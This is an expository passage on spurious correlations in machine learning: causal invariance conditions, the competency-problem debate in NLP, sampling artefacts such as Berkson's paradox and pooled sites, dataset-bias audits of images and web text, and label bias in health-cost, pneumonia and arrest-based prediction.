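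**The label causes the input.** A reviewer decides how many stars a film deserves and then writes a text to explain the rating, so the stars Y cause the text X. Here Z is the film's genre. Genre and rating may be associated, for example because fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to everything. The route that matters is now

X* ← stars ↔ genre

where the double arrow stands for the association. This route is open. Enthusiastic wording suggests a high rating, which in turn suggests a romantic comedy, even if genre has no effect on the wording. Among films with the same number of stars, though, the wording tells us nothing more about the genre. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

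P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y) for every y.

For the favourable outcome, this condition means that the equal opportunity gap is zero. The full condition, which also covers the unfavourable outcome, is called equalized odds.

The second condition can also apply when the input causes the label, if the association between Z and Y comes from how someone selected the data instead of from a common cause. Veitch and colleagues prove this for associations they call purely spurious, where anyone who knows Z and X* learns nothing more about the label from the rest of the input. (When Z is a protected attribute, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness.)

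It matters which condition a builder enforces. In the cow example, let the animal be the cause of the photo and the background be Z. The outline-only rule ignores the background and is right 90% of the time for each animal on either background, so it satisfies the second condition. But it answers "cow" for 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the green photos and only 14% of the sandy ones. That is a 72-point gap under the first condition, and it arises because most of the animals on grass are cows. Penalising the gap would push the classifier away from a rule that already ignores the background.

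Veitch and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they trained a language model to predict from a review whether a product belonged to the category "Clothing", with sentiment as the excluded attribute. The second condition was appropriate because the product affects the text. Penalising violations of the first condition made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without a penalty.

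The right condition brings a guarantee about new settings. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) derives it in a few lines. If the prediction is independent of Z given the label, then

P(f(X)) = Σ P(f(X) | Y = y) P(Y = y), summed over the labels y,

and the relation between Z and the label does not appear anywhere on the right. If that relation changes while the proportions of the labels stay the same, accuracy stays the same, which is why the outline-only rule keeps its 90% at every q.

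A predictor can satisfy the independence condition without being counterfactually invariant. Changing the genre might raise the predictions for half the reviews and lower them for the other half, so that the totals match even though every individual prediction changes. *DISCO* (2025) shows that, under an assumed causal graph in which the label causes the input, independence given the label does force some counterfactual effects on the prediction to zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the prediction for each individual input stays the same.

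Counterfactual invariance can also exclude useful information. Suppose a phrase appears in a review only if the film is both good and a comedy. The phrase then proves the film is good in any collection of reviews. But changing the genre would remove the phrase, so an invariant predictor has to ignore it. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance when the association is purely spurious and no value of Z completely determines the label. Outside those conditions, invariance may reduce accuracy everywhere.

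### Competency problems

For language, some researchers have proposed a definition that requires no environments and no named attribute. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. A review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader knows that the word also appears in "not amazing" and in sarcasm, and judges the whole sentence. They call a task a competency problem if, for every word,

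P(label | word) = 1 / (number of labels).

Any departure from this counts as spurious. They concede that "amazing" is a useful feature for someone who only wants to sort film reviews. Their claim applies to people who want to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment, so here too, whether the correlation is unwanted depends on the purpose.

They explain the departures with a simple model of how people produce data. Imagine a writer who thinks of examples containing "amazing", half of them positive and half negative, but discards a negative one with probability r and starts again. Positive examples then make up

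(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

of the examples with that word. If r is 0.5, the share is 67%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 67% and only makes the estimate more certain.

To find affected words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of a proportion:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label and p₀ is the share expected without bias. They applied it to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three labels, p₀ is 1/3.

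Take an invented word that occurs 900 times, 360 of them in contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.40 and

z = (0.40 − 0.333) / √(0.222/900) = 4.24.

If this were the only word tested, that would be very strong evidence. But testing all 28,000 words in the vocabulary would produce many false alarms, so Gardner and colleagues divide their 1% significance level by 28,000. This raises the threshold for z to about 4.96, which the word does not reach. If it occurred 3,600 times with the same 40% share, z would be 8.49 and the test would flag it. The test therefore measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation, which depends on the size of the dataset as well as the size of the correlation. A flagged word may be only slightly associated with its label.

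Slight associations may still matter. Gardner and colleagues took a small language model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input, leaving the other sentence blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". One-word inputs are very unnatural, and models have changed a great deal since 2021. *UNMASK* (2026) instead uses real examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one associated with it. It tests whether the model predicts the cue's label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent.

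### Replies to the competency argument

Eisenstein (2022), one of Veitch's co-authors, objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the definition treats very different correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label. Reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

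He makes the point precise with an artificial grammar. Each review consists of a food, then "was", "wasn't" or something similar, then an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the last two parts. A number α controls how often pizza appears in positive reviews. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the opposite combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, a review that mentions pizza is positive with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, although replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would never change a review's sentiment.

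The reverse also happens. If writers used "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", and "wasn't delicious" as often as "was disappointing", then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" alone would predict the sentiment, even though changing either word would flip it.

| Word in the toy reviews | Predicts the sentiment alone? | Does changing it change the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|
| "pizza", when reviewers prefer pizza | yes | no |
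| "delicious", with negation rare | yes | yes |
| "delicious", with negation perfectly balanced | no | yes |

Only the first row is spurious in the causal sense. Real language almost never has the perfect balance in the third row, so nearly every word will violate the competency condition, and a builder can't tell from a list of violations which ones to worry about. Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though, according to a plausible causal model, changing them would not affect the label. That seems the better rule for someone cleaning a dataset, but it requires knowledge of the task that the z-test does not provide.

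Researchers have long objected to models that treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, yet adding "not" to a sentence often does change the right answer. Eisenstein admits that neither definition can distinguish "not" from "delicious". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such cases, where the label depends partly on the suspect word, are the more common kind in language tasks. In these cases, a model would be wrong either to ignore the word or to rely on it alone.

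Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, criticise the remedy that the competency argument suggests, which is to balance the data until no word predicts a label. Their example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" means positive, and get "not very good" wrong. Removing that shortcut would require balancing pairs of words too, but the pairs are the only signal in these four phrases. In general, once every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the dataset contains no signal.

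Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. They accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, but they object to the goal of removing all of them. Asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, a sensible reader would have answered Joe Biden, although the right answer would have been different for a question about 2019 or about a television series. Understanding language involves defaults like this, which are correlations that sometimes fail.

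A later theorem supports part of Gardner's concern. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small neural network on a task where, as in the four phrases, the label depends on a combination of two features and neither is informative alone. The data also contain a third feature that predicts the label by itself. When this feature's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, standard training inevitably lets it dominate and suppress the combination. An easy cue can therefore stop a network from using the harder pattern, even if not every easy cue is spurious.

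### What has to come from outside the data

To choose between the two independence conditions, a builder has to know whether the input causes the label, and observational data alone may not settle it. For any two quantities,

P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y).

The left side describes a world that produces the input first and then the label, and the right side describes one that produces the label first. Both worlds yield the same data. Bell and Wang make the general point that anyone who defines spurious correlations as non-causal must then establish causation.

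Knowing how the labels were produced often helps establish the causal direction, but not always. If a radiologist labels an X-ray by looking at it, the image causes the label. If the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes both the label and the image, so the causal direction changes even though the images may be identical. Arjovsky and colleagues use the biopsy as an example of a label that doesn't come from the input. For text, Eisenstein notes that either direction can be defensible, because a writer may have had the sentiment in mind before writing, while an annotator has to read the text to label it.

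The graphs may be too simple. Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the input that Z does not affect has no other connection to Z. Suppose Z is genre, and younger reviewers watch more comedies and write shorter reviews. Genre then has no effect on length, but the two are correlated, and enforcing independence from genre would needlessly discard some of the information in length.

Unsupervised methods for finding spurious correlations have the same limit. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* gives a guarantee for its method only under assumptions about how the correlation arose, and the guarantee becomes empty when the correlation is natural to the task.

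Builders can often work without a complete causal graph. Eisenstein gives the example that replacing one actor's name with another's in a film review should not change the review's sentiment, even though some actors appear in better films and so their names predict good reviews. Someone who knows films can state this without a causal model of the rest of the language, and can then test a classifier by swapping the names.

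## Correlations created by how the data were sampled

A record may be in a dataset because a patient came to a clinic, a photographer uploaded a picture, or a program selected a web page. If whether a record is included depends on its features or label, the selection can create a sampling artefact or hide a real correlation. Both problems are hard to spot because every individual record may be accurate.

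### Selection on an outcome

Suppose 10% of a population of 1,000 people have condition A and 10% have condition B, independently. Then 10 people have both, 90 have only A, 90 have only B and 810 have neither. A clinic that treats both conditions sees only the 190 people with at least one.

| | Have B | Do not have B | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, people with A | 10 | 90 | 10% |
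| Population, people without A | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Clinic, people with A | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Clinic, people without A | 90 | 0 | 100% |

People come to the clinic only if they have A or B, so any patient without A must have B. This selection makes A seem to protect people from B in the clinic's records. In the same way, if a lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler must have been on. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946.

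A model trained on these records would learn to predict B for everyone without A and for nobody with A. That rule is right for 180 of the 190 patients, or 95%, and it would do equally well on held-out records from the same clinic. In the whole population it would be right for only 180 of 1,000 people, or 18%, because it would predict B for all 810 people who have neither condition.

The builder's only clue is that everyone in the records has at least one of the two conditions. Real clinics also see some people who turn out to be healthy, which hides the clue, but the correlation remains. If the clinic also saw a tenth of the 810 people with neither condition, 90 of its 171 patients without A would have B. That is 53%, still five times the rate among patients with A.

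Selecting on the label alone does less damage. Researchers who study a rare disease often recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Each symptom keeps its usual rate within each group, but it predicts the disease too strongly, just as a cow-like outline predicted a cow more strongly in the balanced collection than in the one with few cows. The builder would see an implausibly high disease rate and could correct for it. The builder could not correct the clinic's records this way, because they contain nothing about the 810.

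### Incomplete lists, pooled sites and chance

Selection on an outcome can also happen when a builder samples from an incomplete list. Suppose a city studies asthma using its register of family doctors' patients. Of 100 recent arrivals with asthma, 20 have a severe form and 80 have a mild one. All 20 people with severe asthma register with a doctor, but only 20 of those with mild asthma do. Severe asthma therefore makes up half of the cases among recent arrivals on the register, but only a fifth of the cases among all recent arrivals. A model could learn that recent arrival predicts severe asthma, and the builder would find the correlation plausible and see no sign of missing data. Comparing the register with a census might reveal the shortage of recent arrivals, but not which of them are missing.

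If everyone in a group is equally likely to be missing from the data, the correlations within the group remain, but the model has fewer examples to learn them from. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) lists such gaps as representation bias.

Pooling data from several sites can create a correlation that exists at none of them. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 scans. At the first, 30% of patients have a disease and staff save 90% of scans in portrait format. At the second, 2% have the disease and staff save 10% of scans in portrait format. Within each hospital, the format has nothing to do with the disease. In the pooled data, 272 of the 1,000 portrait scans show the disease (27%), compared with 48 of the 1,000 landscape scans (5%). The metal token in the chest X-ray study could likewise indicate which hospital a scan came from.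 If someone recorded the site, the builder can detect this artefact by checking whether the correlation disappears within each site.

Some correlations come from chance alone. If a group has eight people, each with a yes-or-no label, and a coin toss decides a feature for each person, the feature will match all eight labels, or be the opposite of all eight, with probability 2/2⁸, or 1 in 128. A dataset with 1,000 such features will contain about eight that predict the label perfectly in this group, but these correlations would not hold in new data. With 80 people, a perfect match would almost never happen.

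### Telling datasets apart

Many datasets come from convenient sources, such as photo-sharing sites and search engines. Someone building a dataset may not notice its peculiarities by looking at it alone, because all the examples came from the same source. Comparing it with another dataset reveals them.

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) made this comparison in a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections used in object recognition research and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. On new images it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The collections had different purposes, which explains part of this accuracy, so they repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for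 guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

These differences affected how well classifiers worked on other collections. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on six collections and scored them by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on the collection each was trained on and 27.5% on the others. The choice of pictures without the object also affected performance. When Torralba and Efros tested object detectors on such pictures from all six collections instead of one, performance fell by about 20% for three popular collections.

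Later collections were much larger and more varied, and their builders hoped they would be less biased. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the web) and DataComp (images from a general archive of web pages). They trained a modern network on a million images from each, and it identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection, and a network could not tell which sample a new image came from.

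Researchers disagree about what the networks were using. Liu and He thought the networks used more than technical traces such as image compression, because accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% when they added noise, blurred the images or altered the colours. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed most of the information from each image and trained new networks on what was left. For comparison, their network reached 82.0% accuracy on the original images.

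| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, offer a different explanation. The three collections contain images of different typical sizes, and shrinking them all to one size for training leaves faint traces of the original size. They trained three networks to identify an image's source collection, then tested them on meaningless computer-generated textures. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. An extra resizing step, meant to blur the traces, cut accuracy on real images from 84–87% to 68–72%. Networks trained only on the detail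 lost in resizing reached 88–89% accuracy. When the images were grouped by content, without using the collection labels, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

Image size clearly matters, but these results don't show that it is nearly everything. Resizing also removes some content, such as the fine edges of objects. Grouping by content can miss a difference in proportions, such as one collection having twice as many beaches as another. Captions reveal little about how many pixels an image had, yet captions alone gave almost twice the accuracy of guessing. The networks probably used both image size and content. Both teams also found similar differences in content, with more outdoor scenes in YFCC and more product pictures or digital graphics in DataComp.

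Traces of image size are the harder problem for a builder because nobody would notice them by looking at the images. If most pictures of one class come from one website, a network can learn to recognize the website instead of the class. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes how to check for this by cutting a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each image and training a classifier on the patches. If the classifier can still identify the object, something about how the images were collected reveals the class.

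### Gender Shades and later audits of face analysis

A dataset can be unrepresentative without being unfair to anyone. Liu and He give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is a very poor sample of the world but mostly free of social bias. Datasets of pictures of people often have both problems.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of face photographs and 86.2% of another. They assembled a more balanced set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a face as male or female. The products' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

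A builder who checked only overall accuracy on the older collections could easily have missed this, because darker-skinned women counted for little in the average. The audit doesn't prove that the products' training data caused the errors, since the companies had not published those data, but the skewed public collections make that explanation plausible.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested updated versions of the three products on the same photographs. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon's and Kairos's products, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Because the second audit reused the photographs, it can't rule out that companies had tuned their products to that test.

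In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched two people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. This fits the idea that the choice of training photographs matters, although the developers' methods may have differed in other ways.

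### How filters change web text

Builders of language models usually filter text after collecting it. Most large open collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. Builders extract the text, keep pages that a program identifies as being in the right language, drop very short or garbled ones and delete duplicates. Many then remove pages that contain words on a blocklist, or that a second model scores as toxic or low-quality.

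Even small differences between sampling procedures leave detectable patterns in the text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, applied the "Name That Dataset" test to C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three collections derived from Common Crawl through similar steps. A small language model identified the source of a passage 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it scored 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Formatting partly explained the model's accuracy. When another model rewrote the passages and avoided unnecessary formatting, accuracy on these two collections fell from 87% to 66%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

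Filtering can remove dialect text at several steps. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language identification programs are unreliable for minority dialects, and that some quality models were trained on a narrow set of examples of good text. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cites a finding by Gururangan and colleagues that quality filters disproportionately reject text in non-standard varieties. It also links the resulting shortage of such text to models performing worse when people use those varieties.

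*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured the shortage of African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, by running a dialect classifier over 12 open collections. The share of documents in the dialect was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, and ranged from 0.007% to 0.18% in the other 11.

C4 exists with and without its blocklist, so we can measure the effect of that single filter. The blocklist removed about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those in African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604). Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language.

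The dialect classifier was built for tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. Native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents it selected and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Some of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true shares are therefore uncertain, and a filter that removes such lists may not be removing anyone's speech.

The text that remains after filtering can also misrepresent a group. In filtered C4, about 12% of the documents classified as African American Language overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The native speakers thought that 51% of the texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Many of those looked machine-written, and others came from company accounts imitating the dialect. A model can therefore learn to associate the dialect with lyrics and advertising more strongly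 than its everyday use justifies.

Which groups lose more text depends on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web text that mentioned identifiable people. A blocklist of mostly sexual terms removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. A quality filter modelled on pages popular with Reddit users removed more of the text about men, with 44.6% of sentences about Western men removed compared with 33.1% for Western women. A builder who used both filters would need to measure their combined effect, because it can't be predicted from the separate results.

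A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The same blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged slightly less of the transgender group's sentences (3.5%) than of the cisgender group's (5.7%). Because the audit left out sentences that no filter flagged, these percentages don't measure how much text about each group a builder would lose. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the flagged ones, though the team had chosen many of the 500 because the automated systems disagreed on them.

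A filter can also create a correlation between a language and a subject. To exclude Russian state propaganda, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) sorted its Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the total. This may well remove propaganda, but it also removes Russian-language criticism of it and ordinary writing on the same subjects. In the remaining data, text about these subjects is less likely to be in Russian than before.

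Filtering doesn't have to reduce the share of smaller languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, extended English quality filters to more than 100 languages. They kept the best-scoring 10% of documents within each language, rather than across all languages. Models trained on the result did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. This is good evidence that a quality filter can work across languages, but it leaves open whether filtering reduces the share of dialects, since documents in a dialect are still ranked against those in the standard variety. The regional tests measure knowledge of places and customs, so a model could do well on them and still understand a local dialect badly.

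*FineVision* (2025) cites work in which keeping only the English captions in image-caption data raised scores on Western-centred tests but made models worse at recognising other cultures and less accurate for poorer households. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the filter improved the model.

### Whether more data helps

Collecting more data does not remove a systematic sampling error. Suppose half of a population supports a proposal, and a website records the opinions of 12% of supporters and 10% of opponents. Supporters then make up 12/22, or 54.5%, of the website's records, however many there are. The typical error of a random sample of n people is 0.5/√n, which equals the website's error of 4.5 percentage points when n is 121, so a random sample of 121 people would be about as accurate as a million of the website's records.

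So the value of more data depends on what caused the artefact.

| Cause | Effect of more records from the same source | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a small group | Reduces the artefact if the group grows too | More members of that group |
| Selection on an outcome | None | Records of people who did not meet the condition for entry |
| Incomplete list | None | A second list, or a census for comparison |
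| Convenient source | None | Sources with different habits and users |
| Pooled sites | None while case rates differ | Similar case rates at every site, or comparisons within sites |
| Filtering | None under the same filter | The discarded text, or a different filter |

The collections that Deas and colleagues studied illustrate both effects. FineWeb has 48.6 billion documents, hundreds of times as many as the Pile, an older collection, but a smaller share of them are in African American Language (0.03% against 0.08%). FineWeb still contains far more text in the dialect, an estimated ten million documents or more against about 109,000. A model trained on all of FineWeb would have more examples to learn the dialect's grammar from, but any skew in their topics would remain.

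Adding sources can help even when the total amount of data stays the same. Liu and He trained networks on each of six image collections and on an equal mixture of all six, using the same number of images each time. The mixture gave the lowest average error across the six. Mansour and Heckel found that a model trained on a mixture of seven web text collections predicted text in two outside benchmarks better than any model trained on a single collection. On each collection's own text, though, the model trained only on that collection did best.

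Neither experiment used data with labels such as "sick" and "healthy". When data have such labels, mixing sources can recreate the problem of the two hospitals, so the builder also needs to compare how often each label occurs in each source. The sources may also all lack the same material. All seven of Mansour and Heckel's collections come from Common Crawl, so no mixture of them can include conversations that nobody put on the web.

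Collecting more data is therefore an incomplete remedy. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 students with some training in machine learning to explain harms caused by models and suggest solutions. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed more comprehensive collection. Black and colleagues agreed but thought the answer was too vague to act on. For the clinic, a specific and useful answer would be to find out how often B occurs among people who have neither A nor any reason to visit.

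## Correlations created by wrong assumptions about labels and measurements

A dataset can include every member of a population and still mislead, if a recorded quantity is not what the builder takes it to be. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of height as people report it on dating websites:

reported height = true height + error

Men and women both overstate their height on these sites, and men do so more often and by larger amounts, so the errors don't cancel out over many people. Even a model trained on every profile in a country would learn too large a height difference between the sexes. Label bias is systematic error in a label that affects one group more than another. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that models can amplify this bias as well as inherit it.

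Unlike height, most of what builders want to predict can't be measured directly. Medical need and dangerousness are examples of what social scientists call constructs, which people have to infer from something they can observe. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and distinguish it from reliability, which is whether repeating the measurement gives the same result. One of their examples is a measure of teachers based on pupils' test results. It is plainly unreliable, since an experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A reliable but invalid measure is harder to notice, because the usual test on held-back examples uses the same measurement as the training data.

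### Health costs as a label for medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to help choose patients for them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with its inputs and the patients' later costs and medical records.

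The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm treated the two groups alike when judged by cost, but not when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

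Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including barriers such as transport and work, discrimination, and distrust of doctors. Given this gap, an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

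"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" reports a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients automatically put forward for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

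| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each label is defensible, and each model predicted the other outcomes reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

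The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. In total, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, but the 84% probably overstates the new label's benefit. The manufacturer measured the improvement in terms of health conditions, which the new label was partly designed to predict. Conditions also appear in the records only if someone diagnosed them, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that barriers to care lead to underdiagnosis, so the new label may still understate need among some of the same patients.

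Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The cost label shows why checking only one of them is not enough. The answers below combine their analysis with the hospital's figures.

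| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Yes, sicker patients generally cost more |
| Content | Does it capture the whole concept and nothing else? | No, it also reflects access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other accepted measures of the concept? | Partly, but Black patients cost less at the same number of conditions |
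| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other concept? | Yes, access to care, which differs by race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Not equally, since equal scores went with unequal health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people already know about the concept? | Barely: Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions, but their average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' at the 50th |
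| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Healthier white patients take places from sicker Black patients |

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A label can also mislead even when its accuracy is undisputed. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than others.

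Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their risk of dying. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The builders misunderstood the label. "Died" in the records meant "died after the care these hospitals gave", but the decision to admit someone depends on whether they would die if sent home. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the records would rank asthma patients as the safest to send home, where their risk would be four times what it predicted. As with the chest drains, testing at more hospitals might not expose the fault.

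The project's neural network never made decisions about real patients. (*Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) quotes an account that wrongly describes a model instructing doctors to send people with asthma home.) On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features. The team still chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, a person could see the weight on asthma and change it. The team worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had found.

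There probably were some. Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed records of 14,199 of the patients using a newer type of model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. It was at least as accurate as less readable methods, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the team again suspected that early or aggressive treatment was the reason. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary of this work, also includes heart disease among these conditions.

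The readable curves also showed that heart rate was a misleading feature. It was recorded as zero for 91% of the patients, because staff entered zero when they had not measured it or assumed it was normal. A builder who took these zeros as measurements would have misread the heart rate of most patients.

Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it. Deleting it may not be enough, since many of the same patients could still get a lower score for chronic lung disease. An expert can't get the right value from the records either, because they contain few asthma patients who went without aggressive treatment.

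### Arrests as a label for crime

Courts and prisons use software to estimate whether someone will commit another crime, but the software usually learns from arrests. COMPAS, a tool used in US courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts innocent people who are arrested as reoffenders and misses reoffenders the police never catch.

Suppose 30% of the people released in each of two districts reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one district and 30% in the other, so the rearrest rates are 18% and 9%. A model that uses the district as a feature will give people in the first district twice the risk score. Without that feature, it would correctly rate the two groups as equal, but it would do worse on a test against rearrests, so the builder might put the district back.

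*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) compared otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data and found a gap in recorded reoffending of between 12.42% and 19.01%, depending on the method. It treats the gap as a strong indication, but not proof, of bias in arrests. Any difference in behaviour that the comparison did not control for would also contribute to the gap.

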